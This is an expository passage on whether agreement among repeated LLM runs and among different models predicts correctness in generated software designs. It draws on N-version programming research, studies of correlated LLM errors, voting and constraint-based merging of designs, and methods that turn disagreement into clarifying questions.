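These studies had tests or answer keys, and their results differ too much between models and tasks to predict what will happen with a particular team's designs. A team can find out by having experts label a sample of design elements:

1. Choose a dozen or more requirements documents. Before generating anything, have an expert list the elements that each one needs.
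2. Generate ten designs for each document with the model, prompt and settings that the team will use, and match their elements.
3. Group the elements by inclusion frequency. Draw about 60 from each group, because a simple random sample might contain few from the middle.
4. Have two reviewers judge each element as necessary, acceptable or wrong without seeing its frequency. Decide beforehand whether "acceptable" counts as right, and report how often the reviewers disagree.
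5. Calculate the share judged right in each group, with an interval from resampling the documents.

Ding plotted agreement against the share of right answers in the same way. Here are two invented results, each from 240 elements:

| Runs that include the element | Useful result: judged right | Useless result: judged right |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 of 10 | 30% | 68% |
| 4–6 of 10 | 55% | 72% |
| 7–9 of 10 | 75% | 70% |
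| 10 of 10 | 95% | 73% |
| AUROC within the sample | 0.79 | 0.52 |

In the useful result, an element's frequency strongly predicts whether it is right. The 95% is still uncertain, since 57 right out of 60 is compatible with a true share of about 86% to 98%, and the range would be wider if errors cluster in a few documents. In the useless result, 73% of unanimous elements are right, but elements that appear in only one to three runs are right almost as often. If the team saw only the 73%, it might wrongly conclude that agreement predicts correctness.

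A rising pattern can also be less useful if it comes mainly from obvious elements. The library's requirements mention members, books and loans, so nearly every run will include those classes and reviewers will approve them, but the team did not need ten runs to find them. The team should therefore calculate the shares separately for elements that the requirements name and those they only imply, and for classes and relationships. Comparing elements within each document also prevents easy documents from creating the whole pattern.

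The expert's list from step 1 can identify necessary elements that appear in no run, which the frequencies can't. If 10 of the expert's 50 necessary elements appear in no run, the model has missed a fifth of what the systems need, even if every unanimous element is right.

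## Whether agreement between different models predicts correctness

A class that one model omits from every run may appear in another model's designs. This is the main reason to compare models as well as repeat runs, but the comparison helps only if different models make different mistakes. Researchers tested the same assumption about human programmers in the 1980s, and studies of LLMs still use their methods.

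### The argument for voting

If three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. With five such models the majority is right 94.2% of the time, and with nine it is right 98.0% of the time. The Condorcet jury theorem (1785) generalizes this result. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the probability of a correct majority rises with the number of voters and approaches 100%. If each is right less than half the time, the probability falls towards zero.

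Agreement between two models can be evidence that their answer is correct, even though two models are too few for a majority vote. If the models are independent and each is right 80% of the time, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. They therefore agree 68% of the time, and they are right in 94% of those cases. The table shows how these figures change when the models are wrong together more often but each is still right 80% of the time.

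| Both wrong | Agree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent) | 68% | 94% |
| 8% | 76% | 89% |
| 12% | 84% | 86% |
| 16% | 92% | 83% |
| 20% | 100% | 80% |

As the errors overlap more, the models agree more often, but their agreement becomes weaker evidence that their answer is correct. In the last row, the second model always gives the same answer as the first, so asking it adds no information.

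The rate of agreement does not show how much the models' errors overlap. The pair in the third row agree 84% of the time, and their agreed answers are right 86% of the time. Two models with independent errors that are each right 91% of the time would also agree 84% of the time, but their agreed answers would be right 99% of the time.

As with repeated runs, agreement is stronger evidence when a question has several possible wrong answers. If a question had four options and errors were independent and spread evenly over the three wrong ones, two models that are each right 80% of the time would be right in 98% of the cases where they agree. Most design elements have only two options, so the table fits them better than this example does.

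### Programs written separately from one specification

In 1978, Chen and Avizienis proposed *N-version programming*, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. Engineers have also used pairs of programs to detect faults. On the Airbus A310, a large enough difference between two programs' outputs disconnected the slat and flap control system, and on Swedish railways a difference turned the signals red. Some researchers proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on many inputs and assuming that the output was correct wherever they agreed.

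In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent.

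Some of the programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different result after rounding. Three points lie on a line when the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these. Studying at different universities did not prevent shared mistakes, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

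Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless. Some proponents of the technique disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

A model published the year before explains why programs can fail together even when their authors never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, let *θ*(*x*) be the share of programmers whose programs fail on input *x*. A randomly chosen program then fails with probability *p*, the average of *θ* over all inputs. Two randomly chosen programs both fail with probability:

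P(both fail) = average of *θ*² = *p*² + variance of *θ*

If two programs each fail on a random input with probability *p*, and their failures are independent, both fail with probability *p*². Their failures are independent only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often because they have trouble with the same inputs.

The same model can describe LLMs. Suppose a third of the questions are hard, and each LLM independently has a 60% chance of getting a hard question wrong but never gets the others wrong. Each LLM is then wrong on 20% of all questions, and two LLMs are both wrong on 12% (a third of 0.6²), as in the third row of the table. The majority of three LLMs is wrong on 64.8% of hard questions and therefore on 21.6% of all questions, slightly more often than a single LLM. With nine LLMs, the figure rises to 24.4%.

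A vote can also help when each model is wrong 20% of the time and any two are wrong together 12% of the time. Suppose that on a random half of the questions, all the models give the same answer, which is right 80% of the time, and on the other half they answer independently. A majority of three is then right 84.8% of the time. So knowing how often pairs of models are wrong together is not enough to predict whether a vote will help.

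*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to programs developed by different methods. Each method has its own pattern of hard inputs, and the variance in the formula becomes the covariance between the two patterns. If one third of the questions were hard for the first model and a separate third were hard for the second, the two would never be wrong on the same question. They would agree on only 60% of questions, but their shared answers would always be right.

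In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with LLM agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more failed together on 429 of a million inputs, whereas 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, and it occurred in all three languages and with several agents.

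Voting still helped on average, with 387 failures for a single program and 131 for a majority of three. However, one program caused more than half of all the failures, and without it the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting corrected this program's errors well because the other programs rarely shared them. It could not remove mistakes that the programs had in common, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

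### Twelve models on 224 problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of independence between LLMs. (This is Rodrigo Nogueira, not the Nogueira who studied feature selection.) Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five languages, in response to three kinds of prompt: a plain request, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a request for an unconventional solution. Five samples of each combination gave 900 programs per problem. The researchers discarded the 41% that failed any of three basic tests.

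To measure whether two programs fail on the same tests, they compare the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance. If there are *T* tests, and the programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of them, then:

*E* = *F*₁*F*₂ / *T*

*V* = *F*₁*F*₂(*T* − *F*₁)(*T* − *F*₂) / [*T*²(*T* − 1)]

*Z* = (*O* − *E*) / √*V*

*O* is the observed number of shared failures, *E* is the expected number and *V* is its variance. Suppose two programs each fail three of ten tests. The expected overlap is 0.9 and √*V* is 0.7. If they fail the same three tests, *Z* is 2.1 / 0.7, or 3. If they share one failure, *Z* is 0.14, which is close to what we would expect by chance.

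The mean *Z* was 2.04 on ordinary tests, and 66% of pairs had significantly more shared failures than expected. On tests of extreme or unusual inputs, the mean was 3.39. Part of this increase may come from the number of tests, because the highest possible score with *T* tests is √(*T* − 1), which is 3 for the ten ordinary tests per problem and about 4.4 for the average of 20.6 unusual ones. The formula also assumes that all tests are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee showed that unequal difficulty is enough to make failures overlap, so a high *Z* does not prove that one model learned its mistakes from another.

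Nogueira and colleagues then simulated voting. Average reliability was 0.88 for one program, 0.90 for a majority of three and 0.91 for a majority of five. They compare this gain with the gain expected if failures were independent:

effectiveness = (vote − average member) / (independent vote − average member)

With five programs, the effectiveness was 0.44, so the vote achieved less than half of the possible gain. The figures imply that independent programs would have reached about 0.95.

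The absolute reliability figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's counts. The paper defines a reliable program as one that passes every test, but the counts imply that only about 68% of the programs left after filtering did so, compared with the reported reliability of 0.88. The paper averages reliability by problem, which may account for some of the gap.

Changing the model helped much more than changing the language or prompt. The table shows effectiveness for groups of five:

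| What the programs have in common | All the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Kind of prompt | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Groups from a single model nevertheless had higher absolute reliability, 0.94 compared with 0.91 for mixed groups. This is mostly because more of the strong models' programs passed the basic tests used for filtering, so more of the single-model groups came from strong models.

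No combination was more reliable than the best single model. The most reliable pairing, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest effectiveness of any pairing and the least correlated failures (*Z* = 0.80). The study did not include the largest models available at the time.

Different failures can also have the same cause. The researchers inspected about 650 partly correct programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same mistake, which was to use a grid's dimensions instead of the arrangement of values on it. Behavioural tests can therefore make programs look more varied than the reasoning behind them.

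### When one correct program is enough

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, partly because they defined success differently. They studied *one-out-of-two* systems, which fail only if both programs fail on the same input.

In the earlier example, each model is wrong 20% of the time, but a one-out-of-two system would fail only when both are wrong, which is 12% of the time. A majority vote of three models failed 21.6% of the time when a third of the questions were hard. Redundancy can therefore reduce failures in one arrangement and increase them in the other, even with the same models.

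A one-out-of-two system needs a way to benefit from whichever program is right. If two programs disagree about whether a loan is overdue, the disagreement does not show which one is right. A safety system can avoid this problem if one response is always safe, such as turning a signal red. Otherwise, the system needs a way to recognise the correct output, which a majority vote does not require.

Almeida and colleagues used 14 LLMs to generate 24,800 programs for each of three contest problems, and compared them with old submissions by people. Their measure is the failure rate of an average program divided by that of an average pair of programs. If programs failed independently at a rate of *p*, the ratio would be 1/*p*. For the results in the table, they removed less reliable programs from each pool until its average failure rate reached a chosen level.

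| Problem | Average failure rate | Human pairs | LLM pairs | Independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,344 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors | 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 100,000 |
| Factors and Factorials | 1 in 100,000 | 2,093 | 1,206 | 100,000 |

A 119-fold improvement is only about a thousandth of what independence would provide. The high figures also depend on the filtering, which used the same tests as the final scores. When the researchers paired all valid LLM programs generated at temperature 1.5, the improvement was 3.5-fold for 3n+1, 4.7-fold for Factovisors and about 1.15-fold for the third problem.

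Pairs of one human and one LLM program usually did better than either kind alone. For 3n+1 the improvement was 6,342-fold at the failure rate in the table, and for Factovisors it was 407-fold. Human and LLM programs often failed on different inputs. On 3n+1, 43% of the human programs failed on about three-quarters of the test cases, compared with only 2.5% of those from commercial models. For some pools, the mixed pairs did better than they would have if their programs had failed independently, which Littlewood and Miller's theory allows.

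These results are compatible with those of Nogueira and colleagues. In both studies, the failures of LLM-generated programs overlapped more than they would have if they were independent. However, a pair can benefit when only one program is correct, whereas a majority vote would reject that program.

### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the Helm leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which covered 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

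More accurate models agreed on more of their errors. On Helm, the researchers' statistical model predicts that two models of average accuracy will agree on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, while two models that are each one standard deviation above average will agree on about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points. By contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than weaker ones.

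Kim and colleagues take the questions that both models got wrong and check whether the answers match. Nogueira and colleagues check whether two programs fail the same tests, but not whether their wrong outputs match. Suppose two weak models both fail on 30 of 100 questions and give the same wrong answer on 12 of them, while two strong models both fail on five and give the same wrong answer on four. The strong pair gives matching answers on a larger proportion of its joint errors, 80% compared with 40%, but has fewer matching wrong answers in total.

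The tasks also differ. The multiple-choice questions that strong models still get wrong may have one especially tempting wrong option, or the answer key may be wrong. Either would make the strong models' wrong answers more alike. The contest problems had no options to choose from, and the stronger models avoided some simple mistakes that weaker ones shared, such as using a method too slow for large inputs.

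Two models that are both wrong about a single design element always match, so the important quantity is how often both are wrong. Kim and colleagues' measure is more relevant to choices with many alternatives, such as how to divide a system into services.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the effect of accuracy from that of correlation. They had pairs of models judge whether claims were true. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between these errors is *ρ*, they both accept a false claim with probability:

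*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

If two models each have a 20% error rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both are wrong is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or the 12% in the earlier example. At a correlation of 0.36, it is 9.8%. Reducing the correlation further to 0.26 lowers it to 8.2%, but keeping the correlation at 0.36 and reducing both error rates to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. A more accurate model can therefore be a better second opinion than one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's.

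The study's results fit this pattern. It covered 15 open-weight models from five families and read their judgements both from their text output and from *probes*, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Joint acceptance varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so a model's family is a poor predictor of whether it will catch another model's errors.

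Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims, exactly one of them true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. For a bank design, a developer could ask the models separately whether an account may ever have two owners and whether it must always have only one. This check catches models that contradict themselves, but not two models that consistently give the same wrong answer.

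### How many independent votes a panel contains

Correlation also limits how much a larger panel can help. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses this as an effective number of votes. For *k* models whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, it is:

*n* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of short texts were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6.

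All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items in the main dataset, and 90.9% of those answers were correct. If models with the same accuracy had made errors independently, almost all of their unanimous answers would have been correct. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other datasets, the best member was more accurate than the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

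Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many items on which they disagreed. Some of the models' errors may therefore be defensible readings of ambiguous text. Similarly, a design element that most experts reject may still be acceptable.

Voting can outperform the best single model even when the effective number of votes is low. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges to check product data for online shops. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed every one of its members. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so changing the family reduced the correlation more than changing the prompt did.

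*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was less accurate than the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro (84.3% against 90.5%). When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Manrique and colleagues attribute the result to these shared errors, but the vote also gave equal weight to models that were right as little as 58% of the time. The models averaged about 75% accuracy, so voting was much better than choosing one at random. A developer without an answer key may not know which model is best, and voting offers some protection against choosing a poor one.

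The researchers also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which they interpret as knowledge that voting fails to recover. But 15 random guesses at a question with four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time, so a large set of answers can contain the right one without giving any way to recognise it.

Close votes and lopsided ones need different treatment. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) had seven LLM judges score proposed solutions, then replaced one judge's vote with a more reliable check. This raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points on 4–3 votes but changed nothing when at least five judges agreed. The second result isn't evidence that the five were right, because five judges still have a majority after losing one vote.

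### Where shared errors come from

Models may learn the same mistakes from the same data. Almeida and colleagues suggest that public code on sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow gives different models common biases. Textbook examples could have the same effect on designs. If most published examples of a library system have no class for physical copies of a book, models from several companies may all omit that class.

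Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs, can also pass on errors. Developers do not always disclose their training data, so models from different companies may not be independent. On Helm, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models, and the overlap alone does not show what caused it.

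Conversely, models from the same company can differ considerably, as Ding's check of three Claude models showed. Manrique and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's, apparently because Opus and Gemini were similarly accurate.

Requirements can also cause shared errors. In the repeat of the missile experiment, Ron and colleagues traced some failures to an ambiguity about how to measure an angle. Two methods were equivalent in exact arithmetic but gave different results under the specification's rounding rule. Similarly, if a library system's requirements state that members can "borrow a book", several models may assume that each title has only one copy. Asking the librarian would fix this more reliably than adding another model.

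Other failures occur when models' outputs follow different conventions from those used in scoring. On the Factors and Factorials problem, most human programs did well, but LLM programs failed often on nearly every test. Almeida and colleagues suggest that the LLMs missed requirements such as the exact output format, even when their calculations may have been right. Similarly, scoring against a single reference design can count a shared style as a shared error.

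Some problems are hard enough that people working independently make the same mistakes. The students in Knight and Leveson's 1986 study did not share training data as LLMs do, and Knight and Leveson did not think their specification was to blame, yet the students still made the same errors in geometry. Using more varied models may therefore reduce shared errors without eliminating them.

### Applying the results to designs

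The probability calculations also apply to designs if *x* is a design decision instead of a program input. *θ*(*x*) is then the share of models that get the decision wrong, and models will be wrong together more often when some decisions are harder than others. For example, almost every library design will include `Loan`, but fewer may represent the rule that a reserved book cannot be renewed.

The measured values transfer less well to designs. The effectiveness of 0.44 and the *Z* scores depend on test suites to determine whether a program has failed. Nogueira and colleagues also excluded six problems because they allowed several valid outputs, which is normal in design. They argue that their tasks were a best case for independence because the specifications were unambiguous, and that failures are unlikely to be more independent in larger systems. This is plausible, but vague requirements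 could also lead models to make different assumptions. No study here has measured which effect is stronger for designs.

One-out-of-two results apply to software design only if a reviewer can recognise the better option. A design that includes `Copy` might remind a reviewer that the library owns several copies of some titles. But seeing two places to put the interest calculation may not help if nobody knows how often the bank will change its rules.

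Measuring whether models make errors together requires judging which of their outputs are correct, which Rouabhia and Hadjadj did not do in their study of nine models. An expert's list of necessary elements provides some of these judgements.

Suppose an expert lists 50 necessary elements, and models A and B each omit ten. If their omissions were independent, they would both omit about two. Here is an invented result in which they both omit six:

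| | B includes | B omits |
|---|---|---|
| A includes | 36 | 4 |
| A omits | 4 | 6 |

*Z* is 3.5, so the overlap is unlikely to be due to chance. Comparing the designs without the expert's list would reveal only the eight elements that one model included and the other omitted.

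## Using agreement to choose, merge or question a design

A developer with several generated designs and no expert's list still has to settle on one design. The developer can take the design most like the others, vote on each element, or let an LLM pick.

### Choosing and voting in the library example

The most typical design is the one with the highest mean similarity to the rest. The table shows the mean similarity for each of the five library designs and whether the design has classes for two things the requirements mention.

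| Design | Mean similarity to the other four | Class for copies | Class for fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.75 | No | Yes |
| A2 | 0.575 | No | No |
| A3 | 0.75 | No | Yes |
| B1 | 0.65 | Yes | No |
| B2 | 0.725 | Yes | Yes |

A1 and A3, which are identical, tie for first place. A majority vote on each class keeps the same four classes that they contain, `Member`, `Book`, `Loan` and `Fine`. Both methods therefore omit `Copy`, although the library may own several copies of a title, and neither produces B2, the only complete design.

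The result depends heavily on how many times each model ran. A1 and A3 raise each other's scores because they are identical. Without A3, B2 would be the most typical design, with a score of 0.70 compared with 0.67 for A1 and B1, and the vote would tie on both `Fine` and `Copy`.

A lower threshold would also change the result of the vote. Keeping every class that appears in at least two of the five designs gives exactly B2's classes, but a developer would need to know the answer already to prefer that threshold. In general, a low threshold suits projects where omissions do more harm than unnecessary elements.

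### Letting a model pick

An LLM can read the requirements as well as the designs, so it could notice that A1 has no class for copies. Similarity scores compare only the designs. But an LLM's choice is not always better, as Choi and Li (2026) found in *ModeX*. Their method measures how many words and short phrases two outputs share. It repeatedly splits the outputs into two groups and keeps the larger, stopping when the groups are no longer clearly separate. It then picks the output most similar to the rest of its group.

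With 16 programs per HumanEval problem, the results were:

| Model that wrote the programs | Average program | LLM's pick | Most typical program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 70% | 65% | 76% |
| Code Llama 7B | 18% | 7% | 32% |

In both rows, the LLM's pick passed less often than a program chosen at random would have. The study used small models, and a current model would probably judge better. On mathematics problems, a reward model, which is trained to score answers, beat typicality by 82% to 78% for Qwen and 63% to 49% for Llama. Typicality is therefore a reasonable choice when no good evaluator exists, at least for problems with one right answer.

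### Why element voting can produce an incoherent design

Voting treats each element separately, but the elements of a design depend on one another. Suppose four of ten runs put a bank's interest calculation in `SavingsAccount`, three put it in an `InterestPolicy` class and three put it in a nightly job. No option has a majority, so the merged design omits the calculation, although every run included it.

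A vote can also break a rule that every run obeyed. Suppose a team forbids circular dependencies between services, and three runs produce these designs:

| Run | Dependencies |
|---|---|
| 1 | Loans on Members, Members on Notices |
| 2 | Members on Notices, Notices on Loans |
| 3 | Notices on Loans, Loans on Members |

Each dependency appears in two of the three runs, so the vote keeps all three, and they form a circle.

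Chen and colleagues found the same problem in flowcharts. About 95% of single outputs from their four LLMs were well-formed, compared with 65% of the flowcharts assembled by majority vote.

### Merging with a constraint solver

Their alternative, AbsCon, keeps the votes but makes the final design obey the rules. It works in five steps:

1. Generate ten candidates from the same prompt at a temperature of 0.7, and discard any with syntax errors.
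2. Take one candidate as the starting point and give each of its nodes and arrows a count of 1.
3. Match each remaining candidate to this combined graph. Add 1 to the count of every element that matches, and add the unmatched elements with a count of 1. Where names differ, keep the most common.
4. Divide each count by the number of candidates. The result is a *partial model*, a graph in which every element has a probability of belonging to the final design.
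5. Have a constraint solver, a program that searches for the best choice allowed by a set of rules, decide which elements to keep.

If *P*(*a*) is the probability of element *a*, and *x*ₐ is 1 when the solver keeps the element and 0 when it drops it, the solver maximises:

Σₐ [*x*ₐ ln *P*(*a*) + (1 − *x*ₐ) ln(1 − *P*(*a*))]

Without rules, this is the same as majority voting, because keeping an element scores higher than dropping it whenever *P*(*a*) is above 0.5. With rules, the solver changes the majority result where needed to satisfy them, lowering the score as little as possible.

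For example, suppose ten flowcharts describe the return of a library book. Nine contain the decision "Is it late?", eight have an arrow from it to "Charge fine", and four have an arrow from it to "Close loan". A vote would leave the decision with one outcome, but a decision must have at least two. Adding the arrow to "Close loan" lowers the score by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Removing the decision and its remaining arrow would lower it by ln 9 + ln 4, or 3.58, so the solver adds the arrow.

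Chen and colleagues tested AbsCon on 326 flowcharts, 100 taxonomies and 300 questions about pictures, which the LLMs had to turn into executable graphs. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1. These are averages over the four models:

| Task and measure | Single output | Element vote | AbsCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowcharts, well-formed | 95% | 65% | 98% |
| Flowcharts, F1 for relationships | 0.777 | 0.760 | 0.785 |
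| Taxonomies, well-formed | 80% | 71% | almost 100% |
| Taxonomies, F1 for relationships | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Picture questions, right answers | 52% | 37% | 79% |

AbsCon improved well-formedness in every task, but its F1 score for flowcharts rose by less than 0.01. On the picture questions, a simpler method came close, with 77% accuracy. It discarded graphs that failed to run and took a vote on the answers from the rest.

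Quality stopped improving at about five candidates for the smaller Llama model and five to eight for the larger. For the smaller model, more candidates slightly lowered the scores on two of the tasks. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because the model kept repeating the same mistakes. The formula cannot remove a mistake that appears in every candidate, because dropping an element they all contain would add ln 0, which is minus infinity.

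Chen and colleagues did not test class diagrams. In the library example, well-formedness rules alone would not bring back `Copy`, because A1 is already well-formed. A rule that the design must distinguish copies from titles would bring it back, but a developer would first have to read the requirements and write that rule. The solver would then choose the same five classes as B2, with a penalty of 0.41 for including `Copy` at its probability of 0.4.

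### When an LLM does the merging

Merging whole design documents with an LLM has worked much less well. In *LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement*, Kanamarlapudi and K (2026) compared 12 workflows on eight architecture tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main designer. They report 520 runs, although running 12 workflows five times on each of eight tasks would make 480. Three LLMs scored the designs from 1 to 5, and the table shows the weighted average scores for seven of the workflows.

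| Workflow | Score | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Review that demands rewrites | 4.64 | $0.43 |
| Review by a different model | 4.61 | $0.27 |
| One design, no review | 4.51 | $0.08 |
| Review by the same model | 4.49 | $0.42 |
| Merge of three designs, guided by a rubric | 4.33 | $0.34 |
| Merge of three designs, no rubric | 3.75 | $0.34 |
| "Dialectical" merge of three designs | 3.66 | $0.33 |

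The three merging workflows ranked last, below a single unreviewed design that cost a quarter as much. The merging LLM received about 25,000 tokens and wrote only 4,200 to 5,200. It dropped the section on error handling from one order-processing design. In an access-control design, it replaced the classes and business rules with a diagram at the infrastructure level, where all three original designs agreed. Kanamarlapudi and K call this loss of coherence the "Frankenstein effect".

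AbsCon avoids this compression because it counts small, named elements and copies the chosen ones into the result, whereas the merging LLM had to summarise three long documents. The studies also measured different things. Chen and colleagues compared graphs with references, while Kanamarlapudi and K relied on LLM judges, which may have scored the merged designs lower partly because they were short. The rubric recovered most of the lost quality, so a merging LLM that was allowed longer output and given a checklist of required sections might do better still.

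Review by a second model scored higher than review by the same model and cost less. A team with two models may therefore get more from having one criticise the other's design than from combining their designs. The result comes from one pairing, GPT-OSS 120B reviewing Gemini's work. GPT-OSS was also one of the judges, but the two Claude judges also preferred the cross-reviewed designs.

### Using votes to order a review

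Reviewers can use votes as a guide without relying on them to decide what to delete. In *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation*, Perez-Acuna, Martín and Yelmo (2026) pooled 24 runs in which models from four families turned ten general security controls into requirements for a particular system. The pool contained all 72 requirements that experts considered valid, plus 111 that they rejected. On average, a single configuration found fewer than half of the valid ones.

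Ranking the items by how many runs contained them put a valid item above an invalid one about 82% of the time. Giving more weight to the more reliable models raised this to 87%. The experts' list appears to come from judging the generated items, so the runs could still have missed valid items even if they found all 72 on the list.

In the library example, `Copy` would rank fifth of the six classes. A reviewer who reads the whole list will see it, whereas the majority vote would have removed it.

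### What disagreement can reveal

Votes can split for several reasons, and each needs a different response. The requirements may be ambiguous, as when they do not specify whether a bank account can have two owners. Two options may both be sound, as with the two places to calculate interest. Or the model may be making mistakes that a better one would avoid.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, measured the first and last of these causes in code. They rewrote clear programming tasks to make them ambiguous and generated five programs from each version. The table shows how often two programs differed in which tests they passed, for tasks based on HumanEval.

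| Programs compared | Clear requirement | Ambiguous requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Two from DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 17% |
| Two from GPT-4 | 14% | 28% |
| Two from CodeLlama | 24% | 39% |
| Across models | 31% | 36% |

Ambiguous requirements doubled the disagreement between GPT-4's runs but added only about five percentage points to the disagreement between models, which often disagreed even when the requirement was clear. When runs of one capable model start to disagree, that is therefore a better sign of ambiguity than disagreement between models. On harder tasks, CodeLlama's programs differed about half the time whether the requirement was clear or not, so their disagreement was almost no help in detecting ambiguity.

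Even with GPT-4, a disagreement between two programs is weak evidence by itself that a requirement is ambiguous. If a quarter of a project's requirements are ambiguous and the rates in the table apply, only 40% of disagreements come from ambiguous requirements (0.07 out of 0.175). Asking models directly whether a requirement is ambiguous works no better. When Yang and colleagues tried this, only about half of the requirements the models flagged were ambiguous, about the same share as if they had flagged every requirement.

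### Turning disagreement into questions

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses disagreement between programs to decide when to question the user. It groups generated programs by their outputs. If there is more than one group, an LLM compares a program from each and writes questions about the differences. The system flagged 140 of 427 basic Python problems and asked roughly three questions about each. With answers from ten participants, GPT-4's success rate rose from 71% to 81%. However, the participants could see the tests for each problem, so their answers may have given GPT-4 details that a real client would not have thought to mention.

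Many of ClarifyGPT's questions are unnecessary, because programs also differ when one has a bug. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on tasks with a known list of necessary questions. Across four newer models, only 17% of ClarifyGPT's questions matched one on the list.

CONTRA begins with the questions instead. An LLM proposes a question with two plausible answers, and the system discards the question if the requirements already answer it. The system then writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if, on some input, at least two of the three programs for each answer agree and the two answers lead to different outputs. Finally, it drops questions that the user's earlier answers have settled. This raised the share of necessary questions to 45% and the share of listed questions found from 28% to 38%.

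The final programs improved much less. GPT-5.5 solved 64.6% of the tasks with CONTRA, 64.0% with ClarifyGPT and 62.5% when it decided for itself whether to ask. Better questions may still save the client's time, but these results give little reason to expect much better code.

The same test could work for designs, although Fang and colleagues did not try it. A developer could generate several library designs with the added sentence "The library owns one copy of each title" and several with "The library may own many copies of each title". If the two sets differ consistently, the design depends on which sentence the client confirms.

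Clients can answer a question about a concrete case more easily than a general question. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had an LLM translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into logic five times. A solver then looked for a situation that one translation allowed and another ruled out, and found one for each of 12 requirements. For instance, one air-detection limit applied from 0 to 200 mL/min and another from 200 to 400, so the translations disagreed at exactly 200. *ClarifySTL* (2026) describes a similar system that writes questions from such differences and lets the user reply that the requirement is not ambiguous.

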